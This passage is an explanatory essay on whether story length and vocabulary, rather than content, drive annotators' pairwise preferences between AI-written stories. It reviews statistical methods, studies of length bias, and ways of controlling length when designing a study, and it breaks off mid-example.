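# Testing whether length or vocabulary explains human preferences between AI-written stories

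## How people compare AI-written stories, and what can distort the choice

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write a whole story from a short prompt. The researchers who build them need to know which system writes better stories, but a story can't be checked against a correct answer, so they ask people. In a pairwise preference study, two systems each write a story for the same prompt, and a reader, called an annotator, reads both and picks the better one. Each choice is called a pairwise preference judgment. A system's win rate is the percentage of comparisons its stories win across many prompts, so a system that wins 13 of 20 comparisons has a win rate of 65%.

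*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, lists studies that used other methods than a choice between two stories. People scored stories from one to five for qualities such as coherence or surprise, ranked several endings, or applied a set of yes-or-no tests to each story. Choosing between two stories is easier for the annotator, who doesn't have to decide what a four out of five means. But it yields less information, because the recorded answer is the same whether the annotator found the second story's characters more alive or took its extra 400 words as a sign of effort.

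For this reason, researchers often report surface measures alongside the preferences. A surface measure is a number that a program computes from the words of a text without judging their meaning, such as the word count or the share of different words. Gurung and Lapata (2025) reported such measures in their next-chapter study, in which models wrote the next chapter of recent novels. Because most of the systems wrote chapters of similar length and word variety, they concluded that the annotators had judged the stories' content. How much such a check can show depends on how researchers collect and count the choices, and on what part length plays in a good story.

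### From choices to a score

Studies differ in whether they let readers rate two stories as equal. *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024), one of the sources for the next-chapter study's questions, showed participants two stories in random order and let them answer that the two were about the same. No participant rated the same prompt twice. *StoryBox* (2025) also lets annotators mark two stories as equivalent, but its interface shows each story's word count alongside the text, so annotators who tend to favor longer stories can see which one is longer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which used 60 pairs of short stories and seven annotators, did not allow ties.

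To turn such choices into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system one positive number, its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the probability that an annotator prefers A's story is

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so strengths of 3 and 1 give the same 75% as strengths of 30 and 10. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. With two systems, if annotators chose A 13 times and B 4 times, the best-fitting ratio of a to b is 13 to 4, and the estimated probability that an annotator chooses A is 13/17.

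The model is most useful for comparing several systems, because it links the comparisons between pairs. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 6 to 1, even if no one compared A with C. Huot and colleagues used it to turn 9,900 ratings into strengths. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted the same kind of model to 137,113 votes on French chatbot answers. In its basic form, the model has no term for the reason behind a choice, so a system's strength reflects whatever influenced the annotators, whether that was plot or padding.

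The formula also has no place for a tie. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) states it for contests that do not permit draws or do not account for them, and Zilinskas and colleagues dropped the ties in their data. Dropping ties can change a headline figure considerably. When Gurung and Lapata compared their main trained system with the untrained one, 13 of the 20 overall judgments were for the trained system, 4 were for the untrained one and 3 had no preference. The trained system therefore won 65% of all judgments (13 of 20), but 76.5% of those in which the annotator had a preference (13 of 17).

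The two percentages also have different thresholds for a lead. Preference probabilities for the two sides add up to 100% (here 76.5 and 23.5), so anything above 50% is a lead. When ties are counted, they take up part of the total (here 15%, leaving win rates of 65 and 20), so a system can be ahead with a win rate of 45%.

Some researchers count a tie as half a win for each side, which would put the trained system at 14.5 of 20, or 72.5%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this remedy and another, by Rao and Kupper, that adds a threshold to the model. When two competitors' scores differ by less than the threshold, the judge cannot tell them apart and reports a tie. A study can also forbid ties. The three undecided annotators would then have had to pick a side, and the result could have been anywhere from 65% to 80%. The psychological-depth researchers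 warn that a forced choice may turn indifference into preference. Annotators with no real preference are plausibly also the easiest to sway by a visible difference such as length.

### Confounds and mediators

Length can affect a preference as a confounder or as a mediator. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines a confounder as a variable that is linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome but is not on the causal path between them. It defines a mediator as a variable on that path that helps explain how the cause produces the outcome. For stories, the supposed cause is a difference in how well the systems tell them, and the outcome is the annotator's choice.

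Suppose two systems write about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter from his daughter. The stories are equally well told, but one ends with an extra 300 words repeating what the keeper has learned. The annotator sees the longer story as more generous and picks it. Length is a confound here because it produced the preference but is not the difference under study. Researchers use the term "length bias" for the tendency to choose a text because it is longer, regardless of what the extra words add.

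Now suppose one system reports the quarrel between father and daughter in a single sentence, while the other writes it out in 300 words, including what each says and holds back. The annotator picks the second story because of the quarrel. That story is also longer, but length here is a mediator, because writing the better scene took more words. Cutting those 300 words to make the comparison fair would remove the scene the annotator preferred.

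The word counts and the choices are the same in these two cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the extra words do. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) contains a real case of the second kind. A model wrote short descriptions of patients from a specification of what each patient thinks and fears. When the specification called for a sense of current threat, the model wrote a richer description of the threat, which was longer and more vivid. The paper argues that shortening the text would have removed the threat, since "the content is the additional words".

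It is often hard to tell whether people prefer a longer text because of its length or because it is better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated texts at three intended levels of quality. In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the text intended to be better was also longer. Annotators chose that text 66.9% of the time, which could reflect its quality, its length or both. The researchers state that even their follow-up analysis of length does not separate length bias from substance. Zilinskas and colleagues note that statistically adjusting for length can remove useful evidence of quality along with the bias, because a longer answer may really be more complete.

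Usage of "mediator" and "confound" varies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which presents a correction for automatic judges, also describes length as a mediator, but an unwanted one. In that paper, the path starts from the model, which can score higher by writing longer answers, good or bad. Here, the path starts from the quality of the storytelling, so padding is a confound and only the words that a better scene needs count as a mediator. The same distinction applies to vocabulary, since an unusual word may be decoration or the only exact name for something in the scene.

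### The next-chapter study

Gurung and Lapata gave their systems a condensed account of a novel up to a certain point. This story information comprised a sketch of the overall plot, summaries of the earlier chapters, sheets describing the main characters, the previous chapter, and a short synopsis of the chapter to come. The systems then wrote that chapter. The main experiment used four systems, all built on a version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, with about seven billion adjustable parameters ("7B"):

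- Base writes the chapter directly from the story information, with no further training.
- Base-Reasoning first has the same untrained model reason its way to a detailed plan, and then writes the chapter from the story information and the plan.
- SFT, short for supervised fine-tuning, writes the chapter directly, after further training to imitate the real next chapters of other novels.
- RL-Trained writes from a plan as well, but the planning model has gone through reinforcement learning, which rewarded plans that raised the probability a model assigned to the novel's real next chapter.

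Three of these systems, Base, Base-Reasoning and RL-Trained, use the same untrained model to write the prose. They differ only in whether that model receives a plan and where the plan comes from. The shared model is reason enough to expect their chapters to be similar in length and vocabulary, however the plans affect the story.

The researchers set aside four novels for the test: *The God of the Woods*, *The Mercy of Gods*, *Where the Dark Stands Still* and *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*. They drew five chapters at random from each, which made 20 pairs for every comparison of two systems, and collected one judgment per pair. Through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, they found annotators who worked in creative writing and whose primary language was English. Each comparison took 30 minutes on average, even though the annotators read only the story information and two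 candidate chapters, not the rest of the novel. The researchers screened the annotators by the time they spent and by how thoughtfully they justified their answers.

Each annotator answered six questions about a pair. Five were about plot, creativity, development, language use and characters, and the sixth asked which continuation the annotator preferred overall. The table gives the overall preferences for all six comparisons. The two percentages come from the study, and the counts are calculated from them.

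| Comparison (first against second) | First preferred | Second preferred | No preference | Win rate of first, ties counted | Preference probability of first, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained against SFT | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| RL-Trained against Base | 13 | 4 | 3 | 65.0% | 76.5% |
| RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 11 | 6 | 3 | 55.0% | 64.7% |
| Base-Reasoning against SFT | 15 | 3 | 2 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
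| Base-Reasoning against Base | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SFT against Base | 3 | 17 | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

RL-Trained beat every system it was compared with, and SFT lost to all three others. The authors report that SFT's chapters were heavily repetitive and that they trimmed some of the repetition before showing the chapters to anyone. The comparison between RL-Trained and Base-Reasoning matters most for their method, because both systems write from a plan and differ only in the planner's training. RL-Trained led that comparison 11 to 6.

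Each preference probability in the table is the share of untied judgments in its own row, so the rows need not be consistent with each other in the way the Bradley-Terry model requires. RL-Trained beat Base-Reasoning at odds of 11 to 6, and Base-Reasoning beat Base at 2 to 1, which together imply that RL-Trained should beat Base about 79% of the time, close to the observed 76.5%. The same calculation through SFT implies only 61%. If one judgment in the first row had gone the other way, making the result 19 to 1 instead of 18 to 2, that figure would have been 77%, so 20 judgments give only a rough estimate of a strength.

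Results differed between the separate questions in ways the overall figures don't show. Against Base, RL-Trained won clearly on creativity (13 to 3, with 4 ties) and language use (12 to 3, with 5 ties). It led by only 9 to 8 on both plot and development, and trailed 7 to 8 on characters. The overall preference for RL-Trained over Base thus coincided with a preference for its language and creativity more than for its plotting. This makes vocabulary a plausible explanation, and is a reason to examine lexical diversity (how varied the words of a text are) as carefully as length.

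### How far the annotators agreed

With one judgment per pair, the main results cannot show whether a second annotator would have chosen the same chapter. Gurung and Lapata checked this on a separate set of 20 pairs, Base against Base-Reasoning, with three annotators for each pair. They reported Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

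Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer about the same two stories. Chance agreement is the share expected if everyone answered at random but used each answer as often as the annotators did overall. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

Kappa was 0.210 for overall quality. If annotators had only two answers and used them equally often, this value would mean that two annotators agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All three would agree on about eight of every 20 story pairs, rather than the five expected by chance. The study also allowed "no preference", so its actual percentages will differ, but agreement was still weak. The authors call it "fair", a label that starts at 0.21 on a common scale whose creators based the cut-offs on their own opinion. Kappa was only 0.060 for language use.

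The researchers chose this comparison because they expected it to be the hardest, and agreement does seem to depend on how different the stories are. Huot and colleagues, whose pool included some stories by human writers, obtained a kappa of 0.46. The psychological-depth study compared closely matched recent models and found a kappa of 0.035 for overall preference, with any two annotators agreeing 51.9% of the time. The study attributes the low agreement to real differences in taste, citing three pairs of stories on which all seven annotators agreed. This is modest evidence, since coin tosses would give about one such pair in 60. Better evidence is that most annotators made overall choices that followed their own answers on particular qualities.

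If every annotator picked the longer story, they would agree perfectly, so a high kappa doesn't prove that they judged the content. A low kappa is at least evidence that they didn't all choose by length every time.

### What the authors concluded

Gurung and Lapata compared the average length and lexical diversity of the chapters from each system. SFT's chapters were shorter and less varied, while the other three systems differed little. They inferred that annotators were not biased towards longer or more varied stories and "instead judged based on story-content". Testing that inference requires knowing how strongly readers favour longer text and what each measure captures. The next step is to compare the systems' averages, and then the two chapters within each pair, because annotators only see chapters in pairs.

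Whether length or vocabulary is a confound depends partly on how the question is worded. The next-chapter study's question on language use asked whether the language was "varied and rich". Annotators who preferred a chapter for its wider vocabulary were doing what the question asked, so for that question variety is part of the quality being studied, not a confound. Huot and colleagues worded their question similarly and also asked whether the story avoided bland or repetitive phrases. The next-chapter study's question on development asked about appropriate levels of detail and complexity. Detail takes words, so for that question some extra length would most naturally be a mediator. Only the study's overall question named no specific quality. It came last, after the question about varied language, and some of the annotators' attention to variety may well have carried over into their answers.

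## How much annotators favour longer text

The simplest evidence on length is how often the longer of two texts wins. If annotators ignored length, and longer texts were on average no better or worse than shorter ones, the longer text would win about half the time. A higher rate shows that length and preference are correlated, but not whether length is a confound or a mediator. Researchers can learn more by changing the length of a text and asking the same people to choose again. One group has done this with legal documents, but the evidence on stories comes from weaker designs.

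### Stories

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, users reply to story ideas with short stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with clearly more upvotes as preferred. The preferred story was longer in 65.25% of the pairs, so they removed some pairs to balance the lengths before using the rest.

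People wrote these stories, not language models, and an upvote is a looser judgment than an annotator's choice. Nobody asked the voters to compare two stories, and many may have read only one. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what else upvotes reflect, and cite research that found personal and social motives behind them. A writer with a good idea may also spend more words on it, and readers may then be voting for the idea rather than the length.

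The way the researchers formed the pairs could also have produced some of the pattern. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had more upvotes. But long stories take longer to write, so later stories may tend to be longer. If they do, the preferred story would usually be the longer one even if no voter cared about length.

The figure also comes from very short fiction. The researchers left out stories of more than 2,048 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), or roughly 1,500 words, and the stories in the final test set average 550 words. At that size, a longer story may be one with enough room to finish its plot, which a novel chapter usually has already.

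Fein and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict which story the voters preferred. With pairs they had not balanced for length, the model strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. This confirms that length helped predict the votes, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did, because a model can easily learn to choose the longer story, and that rule works equally well whatever the voters' reasons were.

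*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length affected annotators' preferences between stories written by language models. Three annotators with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the other from the same model after further training. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The researchers then compared the trained model's win rate for its longer stories with its win rate for its shorter ones. The difference was about as large as chance typically produces, with a z-score of −1.01; researchers usually treat z-scores between −1.96 and 1.96 as compatible with chance. They concluded that the annotators had no systematic preference for longer or shorter stories.

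A z-score doesn't give the size of an effect, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that the researchers split the 500 pairs into equal halves and that the minus sign means longer stories did worse. The longer stories would then have won about 4 percentage points less often, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. This would be evidence against an advantage of much more than 4 points for the longer half.

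The test is limited, however, because it compares one system's longer stories with its shorter ones, whereas an annotator compares two stories side by side. A long story from the trained model may have been paired with an even longer one from the untrained model. Some of the prompts also came from a benchmark with a strict limit of 600 to 800 words, which leaves little room for length to vary. Many of the choices seem to have been easy. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, whereas three people who each independently favoured the trained model 70.5% of the time would agree on only about 38%. Length could matter more in closer comparisons, where annotators have fewer other differences to judge by. The psychological-depth study is one such comparison, and its word counts come up again with the tests within each pair.

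### Answers, summaries and product descriptions

Researchers have studied the effect of length for more years, and with more data, in the practical texts people ask chatbots for than in stories. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from one to five, by whatever criteria they thought important. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. A separate group of crowdworkers marked errors such as repetition. Ratings rose with length until about the point where repetition became a problem, then fell.

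This comparison uses different texts rather than long and short versions of the same text, so other differences may explain part of the curve. Refusals may contribute, because replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" are short, and refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings more than any other error the researchers examined. But refusals made up at most about 3% of any system's texts, so they could explain low ratings only among the very shortest texts.

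The fall at the other end depends on annotators noticing the repetition, and they often missed it. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in different styles and checked a sample of the texts themselves. With ordinary instructions, crowdworkers marked 3.2% of the texts as repetitive and the researchers marked 5.1% of their sample. When the models were told to use complex language and long words, the crowdworkers still marked 3.2%, but the researchers marked 15.2%. For an authoritative and persuasive style, the figures were 1.2% and 10.5%. Annotators may therefore miss padding they would otherwise penalise when the prose is elaborate or confident, as it can easily be in fiction.

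In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) examined how the effect of length changes as the difference in length between two answers grows. Their annotators compared chatbot answers to questions on health, money and local culture in ten Indian languages. Three people judged each of 21,690 comparisons, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 judged the same pairs. For each difference in word count, the researchers calculated the longer answer's win fraction, where 0.5 means length makes no difference.

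Both the people and GPT-4 slightly favoured the longer answer, and the tendency grew with the difference in length. For differences of 40 to 100 words, GPT-4's win fraction for the longer answer stayed around 0.6, and people favoured length slightly more than GPT-4 did. Above 100 words the effect shrank. The researchers had capped answers at 300 words, and they suspect some very long answers contained gibberish, because many of the models were weak in these languages.

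These win fractions also mix the effects of length and quality. The 30 models ranged from poor to very good, and if the better ones tended to write more, longer answers would win more often even if annotators didn't care about length. Watts and colleagues read some of the answers and found that people liked those that used examples to explain things. Examples make an answer longer, so some of the apparent preference for length probably came from a preference for explanation.

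A similar pattern appears in the AI company Anthropic's widely used collection of human choices between chatbot answers. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) took from it for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained models to score answers in line with the human choices, then fitted a curve relating the scores to length. The scores rose steadily with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. This resembles the curve for Hosking and colleagues' human ratings, although these scores come from models, and training can exaggerate a tendency in the data.

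Automatic judges can favour longer text even more often than human annotators do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. The average length gap between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. A study that uses models in place of annotators may therefore need a stricter check on length, and its figures are a poor guide to how strongly people favour longer text.

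### Reversing the lengths

All the figures so far come from texts whose length and quality varied together. In *JudgmentBench*, the text intended to be better was almost always the longer one, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they made the weaker text longer and asked the same lawyers to choose again.

The original texts were answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. In a typical task, the excellent texts were 1.38 times as long as the good ones and about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

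For the new comparisons, the researchers kept each excellent text and replaced the weaker one. If the excellent text had w<sub>E</sub> words and the weaker one had w<sub>B</sub>, the target length for the replacement was

T = 2w<sub>E</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>

This reverses the length gap but keeps its size. If the excellent text has 1,500 words and the weaker one has 1,000, the target is 2,000, so the weaker text goes from 500 words shorter to 500 words longer. The same model wrote the replacement from the same quality instructions, plus a requested word count. The researchers accepted the first complete text that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one. If a text didn't qualify, they adjusted the requested word count and tried again.

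Twelve lawyers made 300 new judgments on pairs they had judged before, with the two texts in random order. They had originally chosen the excellent text 70.3% of the time. After the reversal they chose it 43.7% of the time, so they now chose the text meant to be worse more often.

To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, the researchers used a simple model. It starts from 0.5, the win rate if lawyers chose at random, and adds two components. L is the part of the advantage that goes with being longer, and Q is everything else that favours the excellent text. Before the reversal, length works in favour of the excellent text, and afterwards it works against it:

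before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2L, and adding them leaves 1 + 2Q. This gives

L = (before − after) / 2

Q = (before + after) / 2 − 0.5

In an invented example, annotators choose the better story 70% of the time before the reversal and 45% afterwards. Then L = (0.70 − 0.45) / 2 = 0.125, and Q = (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.075. The original advantage over chance was 0.20, of which 0.125, or 62.5%, was associated with length. If the two stories were equally long, L would not apply and the model would predict a win rate of 57.5% for the better one.

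The table gives the lawyers' results, with L and Q in percentage points.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent text preferred, before | Excellent text preferred, after | L | Q | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 | 8.6 | 58.6% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 | 54.6% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 | 57.0% |

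About 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the calculation ignores that several judgments concerned the same legal task. But the drop in the win rate was too large to plausibly be due to chance, with an interval of 11.3 to 41.1 points.

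The 66% also depends on the model's assumptions, including that being longer helps the excellent text exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that the reversal changes only length, which is hard to achieve when a language model has to write a new text. To fill more words, the language model may have added useful analysis or padding. The researchers note that rewriting and selecting texts to hit a word count may change their quality.

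Suppose that, in the invented case, lengthening the weaker story also improved its writing enough to lower the other story's win rate by 5 percentage points, apart from any effect of length. The win rates of 70% and 45% would then imply that L and Q are both 0.10, and length's share of the original advantage would fall from 62.5% to 50%. If lengthening the story made its writing worse by the same amount, L would be 0.15 and length's share would rise to 75%.

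Even an exact value of L would not measure length bias alone. The researchers note that good legal work often covers unusual cases and is careful about detail, which may take more words. A lawyer who preferred the longer text because it dealt with an extra objection would add to L in the same way as one who preferred it for its length. The researchers therefore describe the 66% as associated with length and do not call all of it bias.

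The size of the length gap mattered less than which text was longer. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the text intended to be better 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (more than 960 words). The figures in between were only slightly higher, and the researchers found no reliable trend. In the Indian-language study, by contrast, the effect grew with the gap, but over gaps of up to 100 words, in answers of no more than 300. Most of the gaps between the legal texts were far larger, so both results would fit an effect that rises quickly and then levels off.

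### What carries over to fiction

In the legal experiment, practising lawyers judged work in their own profession, and reversing the lengths reversed their majority preference. This makes it hard to assume that experts are immune to length, and creative writers judging stories could be influenced in the same way. However, there are good reasons not to apply the 66% figure to them.

Annotators' preference for longer text depends partly on how long they spend reading. In the original legal study, the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 500 words at an ordinary speed. The two texts often differed in length by more than that, so the lawyers must often have skimmed, even though each compared the same three texts in three pairs and didn't have to read everything afresh each time. The researchers suggest that the lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring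 the longer text. Annotators in the next-chapter study spent half an hour on average. Someone who has read both chapters has less need to use length as a clue to quality, although length could still affect how substantial a chapter feels.

Extra length is also less reliably useful in a story than in a legal document. A memo that covers one more risk is usually more useful to the client, even if that part is dull. A story has no set list of points to cover, and more detail can either make a setting feel real or delay the plot. When annotators answered Gurung and Lapata's question on development, they could mark a chapter down for too much detail as well as too little.

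In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as a judge to compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. But an answer that repeated the same text three times won less than half of its comparisons against the original, and so did a wordy answer full of broad, unrelated details. The researchers argue that length helps mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information, and that it stops helping when the extra words make the answer less coherent or relevant.

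That account fits instructions and explanations better than it fits stories. A paragraph on the exact make of the keeper's lamp contains new information but may still bore the reader. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs, one of the losing stories that puzzled them was a science-fiction tale with plenty of information. They found it hard to follow because it had too many characters for its length and a rapidly shifting point of view. People may also tolerate wordiness less than GPT-4 does. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the wordier of two answers and people chose the concise one, though a single example can't establish a general difference.

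Extra detail can help or hurt a story, so a study of fiction could find no overall effect of length even if length influenced many of the choices. Suppose that in half the pairs the longer story is richer and wins 65% of the time, and in the other half it is more tedious and wins 35% of the time. Overall, the longer story wins half the time. Motwani and colleagues found no significant length effect in model-written stories, which could mean that annotators ignored length or that opposite effects like these cancelled out. An average win rate near 50% is therefore better evidence against a general preference for longer stories than against length affecting particular choices.

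The size of any general preference for longer stories is uncertain, but even a moderate one could affect a small study. If L were 13.3 points for stories, as it was for the lawyers, a system that always wrote the longer story would win about 63% of its comparisons against an equally good rival. In the next-chapter study, the trained planner's lead over the untrained one (64.7% with ties dropped) is small enough that a consistent difference in length could explain it, so researchers need to know how the lengths compared before crediting the lead to better storytelling.

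## Controlling length when the study is designed

If length can sway annotators, researchers can show them stories of equal length. They can request a length, generate stories until the lengths fit, cut stories down, or select pairs that already match. Each method changes which stories the annotators see, so their preferences are about a different set of stories.

### Asking for a length

The simplest way to control length is to put a word count in the prompt. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI-written stories differ from human ones, recorded how closely five language models followed such a request. A model wrote a prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 human short stories, including an instruction to write approximately a given number of words. Half of the targets were between 3,000 and 7,000 words. The average error in the table ignores whether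 a story was too long or too short.

| Model | Average length (words) | Average difference from target (words) | Average error | Stories within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,817 | +575 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3,274 | −2,968 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,155 | −3,089 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,946 | −3,296 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6,651 | +409 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

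GPT-5.4 had the largest average error, although its average length was the closest to the target. It wrote far too much for some prompts and far too little for others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average length. A model that is asked for 3,000 words twice and writes 1,800 and then 4,200 would average exactly 3,000 words, with a 40% error each time.

In a preference study, the difference in length between the two stories matters more than how far each is from the requested length. Claude and DeepSeek received the same requests, but Claude's stories were on average 2.3 times as long. DeepSeek's and Kimi's stories were both about half the requested length, so their averages were only 11% apart. Two models that miss the requested length can therefore be fairly well matched, at least on average, if they miss it by similar amounts in the same direction.

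These were long stories, and models may meet a 500-word target more reliably. Newer models may also follow length instructions better. Language models are poor at counting, so *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) proposes a prompt that makes the model write countdown markers into its output instead of tracking the length internally. Researchers would have to remove the markers before showing anyone the story, and check that they hadn't made the prose stilted.

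The wording of the request should also stay constant. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tests thirteen models on six phrasings of the same exact word count, including "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." Its word counts include headings and any framing text around the answer. For a preference study, counting only the words that annotators will see makes more sense, because an opening such as "Here is your story" would otherwise count toward the target without adding to the story.

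The same prompt can produce stories of different lengths from different models. The psychological-depth study asked all its models for 500 words. Both DeepSeek models tended to write fewer than 400, so the researchers added a sentence asking for a story "as long as possible with rich details and depth" and at least 400 words. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1's stories averaged 585 words and DeepSeek-V3's 490, and R1's story was longer in all 20 pairs. Because the added sentence also asked for more detail, it may have changed the stories' content as well as their length.

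### Generating again until the length fits

Besides requesting a length, the psychological-depth researchers set a band of 400 to 600 words, allowed up to ten attempts at each story, and kept the attempt closest to 500. This prevents extreme gaps, but a 600-word story is still one and a half times as long as a 400-word one. After this selection, the 95-word average gap between the DeepSeek models remained, and GPT-5's stories were 41 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's.

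The main drawback is that the kept story may not be typical of the model, so annotators may not be judging what a user would normally get. Suppose one model writes a story within the length band on half of its attempts, and another, which usually writes longer stories, does so on one attempt in ten. If each gets ten attempts per prompt, the first will almost certainly produce a story that fits, but the second will fail on about 35% of prompts (0.9¹⁰). When the second does succeed, its story will be unusually short for that model, and might be tighter than its usual work or have a rushed ending.

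The number of attempts is therefore worth recording. The psychological-depth study did not record it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether some models had more attempts than others. With those counts, a reader could see which model's stories were more heavily selected. A study could also show some annotators each model's first attempt, whatever its length, and check whether the preference changes.

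A model that almost never follows length requests may have to be left out. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) dropped one model partly because it consistently missed the word limit. It was a base model, which means it had not been trained to follow instructions. Its stories were also incoherent, so the comparison lost little without it, but excluding models for ignoring length requests could in other cases remove models that write well.

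### Limits and cuts

Researchers can limit how much a system writes instead of choosing among finished stories. Gurung and Lapata required each generated chapter to have between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many tokens as the novel's real chapter. If the real chapter had 3,000 tokens, the limits were 1,500 and 4,500. Such limits exclude fragments and excessively long chapters, but one of the two chapters an annotator compares could still be three times as long as the other.

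Length limits can also interfere with the writing. A maximum may cut a chapter off mid-scene, and a minimum may make a system continue past a natural ending. Tighter limits would reduce the differences in length but make both problems more common.

The researchers then cut the generated text automatically wherever one of four rules applied:

- after a marker that signals the end of the chapter
- after lines of more than ten words had appeared three times
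- after a 20-word passage had appeared ten times
- after a 20-word passage had appeared once before, if it contained nine or fewer different words

The third rule allows a normal passage to recur several times before the program acts, and the last rule detects text that keeps repeating a few words. The rules applied to every system, but almost all the chapters they changed came from SFT, the system trained to imitate real chapters.

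Cutting this text probably helped SFT, since annotators would otherwise have seen even more repetition. SFT still lost to all three other systems, so the cuts are unlikely to explain its defeat. But they do affect how to interpret its word count, because they partly explain why SFT's chapters were shorter and may have left some below the original minimum. Researchers who cut text should report the length before and after, and how many stories from each system they changed.

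Cutting text from stories is easiest to defend when that text clearly results from a malfunction. Trimming every story to its first 500 words would match the lengths, but it would remove the ending of any longer story. A system that builds slowly towards a reversal would lose the part that justified the build-up, which would put it at a disadvantage against one that finishes within 500 words.

### Matching and pruning pairs

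With enough stories to choose from, researchers can pair stories of similar length instead of editing them. D K and Hatzel asked annotators which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. To keep length from influencing the answers, they used only human-written stories of 200 to 300 words from r/WritingPrompts. They also required at least 100 upvotes and paired only stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the later writer was less likely to have read the earlier story. Only 44 prompts were left, although the forum has more than a million stories. Length was just one of the filters, but strict matching can quickly exhaust a large collection. The 200-to-300-word range also limits the findings to very short fiction.

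Matching texts for length works only if the permitted difference is small. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts by language models as matched for length. Annotators scored the texts from zero to three. The researchers then paired texts whose scores differed by at least a point, provided at least two of three annotators agreed on which deserved the higher score. They rejected pairs with "significant length disparities".

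The published figures show that large differences in length remained within pairs. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was 1,801.9 for the preferred texts and 593.4 for the rejected ones. The two would be equal if both texts in every pair had the same length. The differences within pairs must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 1,208.5 (1,801.9 − 593.4), about twice that of the rejected texts' lengths. The paper's explanation is that creative writing succeeds at many lengths while mediocre writing follows a formula. This may be right, but with differences that large, the pairs can't rule out an effect of length. A stated limit, such as requiring the longer text to be no more than 10% longer than the shorter, would be easier to check.

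Pruning is a looser alternative. It lets length differ within pairs but removes pairs until the longer text wins as often as the shorter one. Researchers use it on existing judgments because they need to know which text won. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) pruned training data from chatbots. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, the researchers randomly dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. They did the same for other length gaps.

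Fein and colleagues pruned their Reddit pairs in a similar way. They sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by the difference in length, then removed pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced. An invented example with three buckets shows the effect:

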